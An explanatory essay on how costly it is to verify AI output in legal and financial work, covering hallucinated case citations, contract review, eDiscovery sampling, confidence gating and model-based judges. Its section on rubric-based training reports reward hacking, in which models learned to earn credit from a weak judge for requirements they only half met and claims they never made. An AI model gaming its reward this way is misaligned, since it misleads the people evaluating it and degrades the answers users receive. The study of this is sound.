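These rates matter more than they seem to because a brief contains many citations. If each of twenty citations independently has a 1.23% chance of being fake, a brief has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake. At 6.57%, the chance is 74%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous and harder to look up. However, GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT without a legal database. Their finding that court cases were still increasing also predates the decline in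 Charlotin's figures.

Newer models may still go wrong where a statute has changed. In a test of Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that frontier models did well on settled principles of contract law and on older cases, but that confident errors peaked at 31.7% on questions where a 2018 amendment had changed the statute. A model has seen many more pages about the old rule than about the new one. A brief that relies on the old rule can cite real cases and quote them correctly, yet still make a wrong argument. The same paper surveyed 380 law students, and those who had previously come across invented citations reported checking more often.

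### Yuvaraj's paradox, step by step

Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox turns the duties and the error rates into a claim about value. A version of the idea appeared earlier in *Caveat Lector* (2024), which argued that having to verify each answer largely defeats the purpose of using a model to save resources. Yuvaraj's argument goes like this:

1. Models can't tell whether a statement is true or show how they reached it, and lawyers must not mislead the court, so lawyers have to verify the output by hand.
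2. Automatic checkers don't remove this need, because they may have the same flaws as the model.
3. The more important the output is, the more important it is to verify it.
4. The net value of a tool is the time and money it saves, minus the cost of verifying its output.

Yuvaraj concludes that the net value is often negligible.

The duties are real, and the definition of net value is sensible. The claim about automatic checkers reported in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* is too strong. A checker built on a language model may well share the model's flaws, but a plain database lookup doesn't, since it only checks whether the citation is in the database. The claim does hold for checking whether a case supports the point and whether anything is missing. The steps don't show how long verification takes.

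The critic in Slaw objects that lawyers verify everything anyway, including work by junior colleagues, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways. This is a strong objection, because a careful lawyer reads every case in the brief, whoever found it, so a comparison should count that reading time both with and without AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a brief takes fifteen hours without a model, with four spent searching for cases, five reading the twenty it cites, and six writing. With a model's draft, the lawyer still reads the twenty cases, spends two hours revising the text, and does the four-hour search in case the model missed something. The total is eleven hours, about a quarter less. A lawyer who skips the search finishes in seven hours but may miss an adverse decision. The paradox holds when the model saves little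 writing time. If writing the brief took only one hour without the model, and revising the model's draft also took one, a lawyer who checked everything would save no time.

The critic also says many litigators don't read the cases they cite, and rely on summaries or old briefs instead. The commenter, who has practised for more than thirty years, has never seen this. If the critic is right about some lawyers, AI adds more work for them than for careful lawyers, because they now have to do reading they used to skip. Courts and clients would benefit from the extra reading, even if the lawyers didn't.

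### The AI-Powered Lawyering trial

The best experiment on the question is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that first circulated in 2025. In it, 127 upper-level law students completed six legal tasks, using one of two AI tools or no AI. One tool was Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses RAG. The other was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It had no legal database to search.

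Both o1-preview and Vincent AI significantly improved the quality of the students' work, which an earlier study of GPT-4 had not found. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%, with especially large gains in drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some extra hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

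The unaided students made errors of this kind too, which supports the critic's complaint that Yuvaraj compares AI with a lawyer who never makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues' agent also happened to find more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in briefs written before language models were in common use.

The trial is evidence against the paradox, but it doesn't refute it. The students' times include whatever checking they chose to do, but they weren't signing anything for a court and wouldn't have been fined for citing an invented case, so a lawyer would probably have checked more. At equal quality, a 50% rise in productivity cuts a three-hour task to two hours, and a 130% rise cuts it to about 78 minutes. Extra checking would therefore have to take 60 to 102 minutes to cancel the gain. That is hard to imagine for a letter that cites two cases, but quite possible for a brief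 that needs a full second search. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a similar distinction based on practice, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work.

Both tools are old, and a current model would probably produce better work with fewer hallucinations. It is harder to say how lawyers would behave when using one. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview about later research, Schwarcz reported that stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, perhaps because they were tired, short of time, or too deferential to the AI.

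### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have timed practising lawyers while they checked AI-written research or briefs. Yuvaraj gives no timings, and neither does Slaw's critic, who demands time-and-motion data. *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026), in the trade publication *Artificial Lawyer*, claims that reviewing many documents with AI would save a lawyer more than five hours on the first day, but it cites no timings, and the Deloitte survey it discusses has no separate figures for law. GDPval's average review time of 109 minutes isn't specific to law.

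Nobody knows what share of errors lawyers catch, either. *From Process to Evidence* found that existing studies count how often particular tools fail but not how likely a reviewer is to notice. For legal work, rough figures exist for q, the error rate in Lijo's formula, but none for κ, the time it takes to find a mistake. An experiment could measure both the time and the catch rate by giving lawyers briefs with planted errors of all five kinds, timing them, and counting the errors they find. Researchers have run studies like this on pilots, control-room operators and doctors for decades.

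## Checking contracts and large document collections

A lawyer can look up most of what a brief says about the law, but a contract sets its own rules, so there is usually nothing outside it to check them against. Nobody can compile or run it, as they could a program, to see what it does. People carry it out in circumstances that nobody could fully foresee when they signed it. If they disagree about what it means, a judge decides, sometimes years later.

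### Defects in a contract

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark that plants defects in contracts and asks models to find them, describes five types:

- Ambiguity: the contract defines a key term differently in different places.
- Omission: one section lacks wording that another section depends on.
- Misaligned terminology: the contract uses several terms interchangeably without defining them.
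- Structural flaw: a clause appears in two places with conflicting effects.
- Inconsistency: two sections give different deadlines, duties or penalties.

In all five, two passages of the same document conflict, so a patient reader can find the defect without outside information. Programs can also search for "contract smells", an idea borrowed from the "code smells" that programmers look for. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) lists redundant wording, heavy legalese and overlong clauses as examples that can point to deeper problems.

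Other defects are omissions, which don't create a conflict in the text. For example, a software contract may have no clause on who gets the data back when the contract ends. Models may be quite good at noticing such gaps in ordinary deals. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid clauses from people and models and asked them to predict the wording. Models could reconstruct some clauses without seeing the rest of the contract, presumably because the deals followed industry norms. Knowing those norms helps less when the parties wanted something unusual.

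Wording can also look clear until somebody has a reason to dispute it. A 2014 New York case depended on whether a company's "other affiliates" included companies that joined its group after the signing. The court decided that they didn't, but *Judge AI* (2026) describes a study in which language models interpreted the phrase to include them. Matching interpretations from two models are therefore weak evidence of how a judge will read a clause.

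### Four kinds of contract work

The easiest work to check is extracting a term that the contract states outright, such as a fee or a renewal date. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) asked models from four families to extract twelve fields from investment fund documents, and they got every field right, though the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Accuracy fell to about 80% on an arithmetic task, which was to work out whether a closing balance followed from a list of transactions. Ahuja concludes that where checking takes much less work than producing, a tool is worth using even if a person checks everything.

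An answer that a contract lacks a particular term is much harder to check, because the reviewer has to read the whole document. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk and measured how often they wrongly answered that there was no related clause, which it calls "laziness".

Another use is comparing a draft contract with a company's standard positions. In a task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an agent reads one of 50 contracts, applies a set of company rules, and lists the violations and any clauses too ambiguous to rule on. A lawyer can check a reported violation quickly by reading the clause beside the rule, but must read the whole contract to check that the agent missed nothing. A second model can help, but its answers may be unstable. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) points out that a model's judgement on a clause can change depending on whether the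 user asks several questions together or separately. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these changes, because new mistakes and new corrections cancel out.

A draft of a routine agreement takes longer to check, because the reviewer also has to look for anything it leaves out. A novel agreement is the hardest to check, because the right terms depend on what the client wants, what the other side will accept and what might go wrong in a kind of deal nobody has done before.

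### One clause, check by check

Suppose a company is buying payroll software for £20,000 a month, payable at the end of each month. The supplier's draft contract says: "The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim, except for breach of clause 9 (Confidentiality)." The buyer's lawyer would have several questions about this clause.

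1. Does clause 9 exist, and does it deal with confidentiality? A program can check this instantly.
2. Does the contract define "Fees" only once? A program can find the definitions. If there are two, a second model can say whether they conflict, and the lawyer chooses between them.
3. Does the cap match what the two companies agreed in their emails? A second model can compare the texts, and a person can confirm the answer in seconds.
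4. Does the clause contain every exception that the buyer's policy requires, such as fraud or loss of data? A second model can compare the clause with the policy. The lawyer should still read both, which takes a minute or two.
5. Would a court enforce the cap? A model can raise the question, but a lawyer has to answer it, with all the checks that legal research needs.
6. How much money does the cap allow? If the software fails in the second week, the buyer has paid nothing yet, so the cap is zero. A program can calculate this once somebody has turned the clause into a formula and thought of trying the second week.
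7. What counts as "the claim"? It could be the failure, the buyer's first complaint or the lawsuit. If the buyer sues thirteen months after its last payment, the third reading makes the cap zero again. A model can list the readings, but only a lawyer can judge which one a court would probably choose and reword the clause to remove the doubt.
8. Is any cap of this size acceptable? The lawyer has to ask the client, who knows what a failed payroll would cost.

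Researchers have automated something like the sixth check. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiate contracts between a simulated supplier and customer. Another model translates each contract into formal constraints, and a program computes what each side can expect to gain. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing a contract by running it. But the simulation contains only the events its designers included, and if the translating model misreads a clause, the program evaluates the wrong contract.

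Software does the quick checks on this clause, leaving the lawyer with the slow ones, which a careful lawyer would also do for a clause written by hand.

### Tests of drafting and review

The most detailed comparison with lawyers comes from LegalBenchmarks.ai, a research group that gave 30 real drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers averaging ten years' experience. According to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers' first drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, about the same as the average tool. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one task. The study covered 450 drafts, so if every tool did every task, there were only about two human drafts per task.

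The tools and the lawyers failed in different ways. Specialised legal tools warned of serious legal risks in 83% of the relevant drafts and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave no warnings. One lawyer also wrote a 9% penalty instead of the 10% in the instructions, a mistake no tool made. But only a lawyer copied a company's details correctly from a screenshot, and the lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted and avoiding unnecessary concessions.

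The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds, but these times don't include review. Suppose a lawyer reviews every draft from the best tool, keeps the reliable ones and rewrites the other 26.7% from scratch. Rewriting takes 3.5 minutes per task when averaged over all tasks, so the tool saves time only if review takes less than about 9.5 minutes per draft. For the weakest tool, with 44% reliable drafts, the limit is 5.7 minutes.

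*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports some of the few timings of such review. People spent 107 hours grading 600 model answers to questions about contracts, or about eleven minutes per answer. On a different set of questions, two reviewers averaged about five minutes. Graders work differently from a lawyer approving a draft, but the times suggest that premise 4 may be roughly true for short drafting tasks, where the lawyer has to read the instructions and background either way. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers behind the *AI-Powered Lawyering* trial writes that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has in many contexts been slower than producing it directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, but that newer evidence is beginning to favour AI decisively.

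Companies that sell the tools report bigger gaps. In a test by the vendor LawGeex, described in Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*, software reviewed five non-disclosure agreements in 26 seconds with 94% accuracy, while 20 American lawyers averaged 92 minutes and 85%. The team at Onit, another vendor, writes in *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) that the models in its "Better Call GPT" test matched or exceeded human accuracy, but Law360's article on the same test is headlined *AI Quicker At Contract Review Than Attys But Less Accurate*. *Parthenon Law* (2026), written by the developers of a legal agent, reports that the agent was about 70 times as fast as lawyers on a benchmark of 1,251 legal matters. No lawyers did those matters under controlled conditions, so both the human and the machine times are estimates.

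*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) looks more closely at how drafts fail. Four cheap, lightweight models wrote 8,956 clauses covering 22 subjects. Each clause was scored from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (dangerous) on nine qualities, such as completeness and fair allocation of risk. Its final score was the worst of the nine, because one serious defect can ruin an otherwise excellent clause. About 24% of the clauses were ready to use and about 59% needed legal review or correction, though almost none were in the worst category. A typical fault was a liability cap with no exceptions for fraud or breach of confidentiality. Language models did the scoring, and people checked about a tenth of it. One of the scoring models was also among the four tested. Stronger models would probably write better clauses.

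*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tests a small model specialised in Japanese law on both drafting and review. The model scored 0.829 for including the terms correctly when it wrote a whole contract from a list of agreed terms, but it found only 24% of the points on the answer key when it had to spot the risks in a clause proposed by the other side. The two scores measure different things, and the drafting test used only six contracts. A list of agreed terms makes drafting easy to score, but the score doesn't show whether the list left out something the client needed.

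### Sampling in litigation

In the discovery stage before an American civil trial, each side must hand over the documents the other side has properly requested, which lawyers call "responsive" documents. Finding them among millions of emails is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which collecting and processing 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells review software.

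Courts have accepted machine classification for this work since the 2012 decision in Da Silva Moore. In the older form of technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some documents, and software learns from them to predict labels for the rest. With generative AI, lawyers instead describe in writing what counts as responsive, and the model labels each document.

Three numbers describe how well it has done. Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 50,000 are responsive.

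| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software selects | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Software discards | 10,000 | 910,000 | 920,000 |

- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the software found: 40,000 out of 50,000, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of the selected documents that really are responsive: 40,000 out of 80,000, or 50%.
- Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are responsive: 10,000 out of 920,000, or 1.1%.

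In a real case nobody knows these totals, so lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents, called an elusion test. To estimate the share of these documents that are relevant to within a margin e with 95% confidence, they need to read at most 1.96² × 0.25/e² documents. A margin of five percentage points requires 385 documents, and a margin of two points requires 2,401. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the collection. At a minute and a half per document, reading 2,401 takes about 60 hours, while reading the whole million would take 25,000 hours.

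In the example, a sample of 2,401 would contain about 26 responsive documents, so the lawyers could say with 95% confidence that elusion is between roughly 0.7% and 1.5%. If they know the software found 40,000 responsive documents, recall is between 74% and 87%.

A low elusion rate can hide poor recall. If elusion in the example were 3%, the software would have missed 27,600 responsive documents and recall would be 45%. Recall is also hard to measure when responsive documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents in which 2% are responsive. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents gives an estimated recall of 67%, but the true figure could be from 41% to 83%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complained that sellers and commentators had grossly exaggerated how accurately sampling can measure recall.

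### The Redgrave study and the courts

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared a generative tool, aiR, with older software on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Keeling summarised the study in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, whose tools it tested. The review took one lawyer 18 hours with aiR and a team of 24 people 1,123 hours with the older software. Measured against one expert's reading of 1,000 documents, aiR found 88% of the responsive documents and the team found 64%, although a smaller share of the documents aiR selected were responsive.

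Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that most of the difference comes from comparing two different tasks. Junior lawyers made the final decision on the documents the older software selected, but nobody filtered aiR's selections. When junior lawyers also decide on aiR's selections, its recall is 59.5%, compared with 64% for the older software. Cormack and Grossman also found that a much older machine learning method they had developed did about as well as aiR after people had labelled only 2,000 documents. So the saving in this study doesn't depend on generative AI, and courts' willingness to accept a sample in place of a full reading matters at least as much.

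The expert's judgments were also an uncertain standard. He rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked responsive, and they rejected 34% of those he marked responsive. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that after reading aiR's explanations, the expert changed his mind about ten documents he had marked not responsive. Nobody checked whether the explanations were right or merely persuasive. The human team's quality check reported that the team had caught 100% of the responsive material, because the check sampled only what the team had set aside and couldn't detect the reviewers' mislabelling.

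In Schulte v. LinkedIn, a case in a California federal court, generative AI made the final decisions about which documents were responsive, and people checked samples. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the other side nor the judge questioned this. The judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the other side hadn't identified a specific deficiency. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* cautions that the order doesn't bind other courts.

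A week later the parties to James v. Cerebras, a copyright case in the same district, agreed to much stricter terms. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), they must disclose every prompt and sample the discarded documents with a margin of error of two percentage points, and elusion is expected not to exceed 3%. They must also report recall, which matters because of the problem in the example above. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, warns that using one method after another can increase the number of missed documents without anyone noticing. If search terms keep 80% of the responsive documents and the AI finds 88% of those, overall recall is about 70%, and a sample of the AI's discards won't reveal what the search terms lost.

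### Why a single contract is different

Sampling measures how often mistakes occur but doesn't find them all. In the example above, the lawyers would know that about 10,000 responsive documents were missing and could still stop, because the rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the case. Twigger says courts have generally treated recall of 70% to 80% as defensible. That wouldn't be enough for a merger agreement, which isn't ready for the client if the lawyers have probably found only three quarters of its defects.

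A contract also has too few clauses for sampling to help. If one of its 60 clauses has a serious fault and a lawyer reads six at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. Clauses are less interchangeable than emails, since a fault in the liability cap may cost more than all the other faults combined. Even in litigation, a good average doesn't help a party whose missing email would have won the case. Cormack and Grossman write in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) that a lawyer is unlikely to be consoled by a tool that works well on average if it fails on the task at hand.

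How easily an answer can be checked also depends on the kind of question. In discovery, each document gets a yes or a no, so a second reader can mark the answer right or wrong, though readers often disagree. Cameron points out that summaries and chronologies of events have no such answer key, although lawyers buy tools for these jobs under the same licence.

Some contract work resembles discovery. A company that wants the renewal dates from 10,000 supplier contracts can have a model extract them all, then check a few hundred itself. If the error rate is low enough, a few wrong dates will cost less than reading every contract, though the company still has to read its largest contract in full.

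### What clients pay

The prices clients pay don't yet show AI making legal work cheaper. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that law firms' revenue grew 13% while their billable hours were nearly flat, so they earned about 13% more per hour, whereas some lawyers expect AI to squeeze hourly billing. This doesn't show that AI raised the firms' income, because they may simply have increased their rates. But demand grew faster at cheaper firms, and firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using AI more, which the paper describes as consistent with AI giving clients better alternatives to expensive firms. Clients had not moved much of the work to their own lawyers by 2024, when 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal services industry, compared with 28.7% in 2019.

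## Ways to make other work cheaper to check

Premise 3 is that machines can't check most skilled work outside software. This is still largely true of whole documents, since no program can tell whether a contract or an investment memo is sound. But a program can do part of the checking, or show a reviewer which parts of a document probably don't need it. The important measure is then the review burden, the share of a tool's output that a person must still inspect to keep errors within a set limit.

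### Review burden in six financial tasks

Ahuja measured the review burden on six kinds of document work that regulated financial firms do every day, including the extraction and balance-checking tasks mentioned earlier. Models from four families did each task in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just does the task. In the second, it must also quote a source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline if the document doesn't support an answer. The third adds self-checking, in which the model checks its output against the document and corrects it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 configurations three times.

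A configuration passed the demonstration standard if it got one case completely right once, which is roughly what managers see when a vendor shows them a product. Fifty-seven of the 72 passed. The production standard required at least 99% of items to be right across all cases and runs, and the same output every time. Where the tool quoted sources, at least 95% of the passages had to appear in the document, and where it stated its confidence, the scores had to separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. Only 32 passed. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 weren't accurate enough, and the other three were accurate but gave different answers to the same input.

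Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between set-ups.

| Task | Plain | Sources and confidence | Self-checking added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fixed fields from fund documents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Screening names against a reference list | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Checking a closing balance against transactions | 83.3% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Putting clients into regulatory categories | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
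| Summarising a filing with sources | 100% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Comparing terms across four filings | 86.7% | 88.3% | 89.4% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the rest. A summary scored well if the passages it cited appeared in the filing, and a comparison scored well if its numbers appeared there, so a high score doesn't mean the text was correct.

Ahuja measured the review burden as the share of items a person had to check, allowing errors in at most 1% of items after review. Ahuja used half of the cases to find a confidence score above which a person could safely skip an item, then applied that cut-off to the other half. The plain tools gave no confidence scores, so a reviewer had to check every item and the burden was 100%. It fell to 49% with sources and confidence scores, and to 44% with self-checking.

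The lower review burdens didn't always keep errors within the limit, which held in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task with sources and confidence, and in 16 of 20 with self-checking. Self-checking also took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain set-up. If Ahuja had chosen the self-checking cut-offs with hindsight, people would have had to review 47% of the items. Some of the apparent reduction in review from self-checking therefore probably came from reviewing too little.

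This is a small study by one person, who also set the two standards. Four of the tasks used synthetic documents, and the three set-ups only roughly approximate commercial products. Review burden is measured by the number of items checked, but a firm pays for reviewers' time. If an uncertain item takes twice as long to check as a confident one, a reviewer who skips 51% of the items saves only about a third of the time.

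### Quoted sources

A quotation makes checking faster because the reviewer can read one passage instead of searching the whole document. A program can also instantly confirm that the quoted words occur in the source, but it needs a clean copy. In an early count by Ahuja, the software that had converted the filings caused a fifth of the apparent failures.

As with case law, a real passage may not support the claim it is cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web links, and used another model to compare each claim with the page it cited. Among the frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching lowered the rate of support. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls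 to 17% with a limit of 150, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80% to 58%.

These rates may be too harsh, because the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted unclear cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark in which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims. Even at 94%, a report with fifty citations would have about three bad ones, and a reader couldn't tell which from the links alone.

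In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the answers came with sources, but they still agreed 68% of the time. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. *HoT* (2025) tested highlighting the facts in the question that an answer relies on. People took about 47 seconds to judge a highlighted answer and 62 seconds to judge a plain one, but highlighting made them worse at spotting wrong answers, and they caught only 55% of them. Aids that make checking easier can therefore also lead people to check less, and a firm that measured only review time would miss the extra errors.

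### Sorting by confidence

A real example of sorting by confidence comes from Bangladesh, where government staff have been typing up a century of handwritten land records page by page. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, now in government use, that reads each scanned page and drafts the entry. The system scores each field by the lowest probability the model gave to any piece of text in it, because a single misread digit can attach the land to the wrong record. If every field on a page scores at least 0.99 and no rule has raised a warning, a staff member sees the values beside the scan and can confirm them with one key. Staff review all other pages field by field, and a second person approves every record.

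Of the index pages from villages outside the training data, 53% qualified for the quick check. Of these 2,702 pages, 19 contained a mistake. Four operators worked about three times as fast with the system as by typing and were no less accurate. On the index pages, they got 59 of 60 right when checking drafts and 56 of 60 when typing.

Premise 4 is clearly false for this work. But sorting explains only part of the gain, since on index pages even the full reviews were 2.9 times as fast as typing, compared with 3.3 times for the quick checks. The gap was wider on complete ownership records, where staff also had to check names and addresses. Full reviews of those records were 1.9 times as fast as typing, and quick checks were 4.7 times as fast.

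The developers ran this study themselves, and the timing part was small. They also trained the small model on about 130,000 pages that people had already typed, and few offices have such a set of their own documents. The small model scored 95% on the index pages, while Claude Opus 5.5, with worked examples but no such training, scored 79%. Accuracy varied by village. In five of the fifteen test villages, more than 1% of the quick-checked pages were wrong, so Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter cut-off and an audit for each new village.

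Most offices would have to rely on the confidence that a general model states in words or numbers. For sorting, these scores need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they don't need to be accurate. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.95 for the Bangladeshi index pages, but only 0.63 on average for Ahuja's tools with sources and confidence, and 0.52 for summaries.

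Accurate confidence scores matter when a firm wants to know how many errors it is letting through. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on deliberately awkward multiple-choice questions. Five had worse confidence scores than a guesser who picks at random and always says "25%". A firm can correct a model's scores by testing it on cases with known answers. If the model is right only 70% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, the firm can read 90% as 70%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that this kind of correction removed most of the error in four models' stated confidence.

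Even with a known error rate, no single cut-off suits every field. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that fits the checking formulas given earlier. Let q be the chance that a field is wrong, V the minutes a review takes, c the minutes an escaped error costs, and r the chance that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the field costs q × c minutes on average and reviewing it costs V + r × c, so review pays when

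q > r + V/c

Suppose a review takes one minute and leaves 1% of fields wrong. If a mistake loses 600 minutes, as a wrong bank account number might, review saves time on average once the chance of error exceeds about 1.2%. If a mistake loses 20 minutes, the cut-off is 6%. If a tool estimates a 97% chance that each field is correct, it should send the bank account number to a person and accept the other field without review.

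The usual way to guarantee an error limit is to find a cut-off that meets the limit on a sample, then use it on everything else. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) examines this method on nearly 14,000 fields that a Claude model extracted from 800 receipts. The method often fails because a badly printed receipt produces several mistakes at once, so a thousand fields contain roughly as much information as five hundred independent ones.

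With a limit of 10%, a more careful method could accept 32% of the fields. It stayed within the limit on average but exceeded it in nearly half of the tests. The strictest method accepted only 6%, leaving people to review the other 94%. The data were difficult, and the automatic marking counted only 49% of the fields as right. The marking was also too severe, since people who audited the fields accepted by the more careful method found only 1.3% of them wrong.

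### Arithmetic, formats and formal rules

Some parts of a document need no confidence score because a fixed program can check them. It can add up a column, test whether a date is possible, or flag a plot of land that appears twice, as the Bangladeshi system does. On Ahuja's balance-checking task, one model got only 32% of items right, but a program that had the figures would get the sum right every time. The models made no mistakes in extracting fixed fields, so it would make sense to have a model find the figures and a program add them.

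The same approach works for rules that are written down exactly. Under EU financial rules, a large company counts as a professional client, which gets less protection than a retail client, if it meets two of three size tests: a balance sheet of €20 million, turnover of €40 million, or own funds of €2 million. Ahuja included a company that fell just short on all three. A model may classify it as professional because it is big, but a program can determine the correct answer with three comparisons.

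An automatic check also repeats any mistake its author made. Ahuja's answer key listed a client as meeting the thresholds when the client was below all of them. The scoring therefore marked two models wrong for giving the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic safeguard in the study passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result.

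Fixed checks also miss errors that look right. An outdated revenue figure has the correct format, and last year's accounts add up too. Accounts that leave out some of a client's income would still pass every arithmetic test.

### Rubrics in training

A list of questions, which researchers call a rubric, can describe many qualities that people want in a document but can't express as a formula. A language model can then grade the document on each question. This is slower and less reliable than checking with a fixed program, but no person has to do the scoring, so developers can use it to train models by trial and error in fields without an answer key.

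Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science. For each training question, a strong model wrote 7 to 20 items based on a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, another model judged whether a response met each item, and the reward was the total weight of the items it met divided by the total weight of all the items. Suppose a question about sudden chest pain has four items:

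- The response tells the person to call an ambulance (essential, weight 1.0).
- It lists other warning signs (important, 0.7).
- It explains common causes (optional, 0.3).
- It avoids suggesting that the person wait and see (pitfall, 0.9).

A response that meets every item except the third scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90. In the version that worked best, the judge read the list and gave a single overall mark. This raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with a judge that had no list.

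The method still depends on somebody knowing what a good answer looks like. In one comparison, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubrics came from reference answers and 32.0% when they didn't. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than lists written for each question. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the final HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may have come from the trained model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

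*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that this is a real danger. They trained models on rubrics and had three stronger models mark the responses as well. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of newly credited medical rubric items that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically the training judge had credited a response for meeting only half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim it never made. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

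Even then, the rubric could mislead. When three strong models judged the medical responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86% of the prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, so the trained model wrote longer answers that covered more points and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out, for instance, that a stock disclaimer satisfies an item asking for advice to see a doctor before acting.

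*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some rubric items at random at each training step, so that a model can't learn to tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak rubrics before training starts. If such methods work, models will make fewer mistakes in fields like law and medicine, which would weaken premise 1 but not premise 4.

### Models that check models

A firm can also ask a second model to review the first one's work. This is more useful if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer that catches four in five of the wrong drafts lets through errors in 2% of all drafts. If the reviewer shares the first model's misconceptions and catches only one in five, that figure is 8%.

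Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far models share their mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they agreed. The test included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

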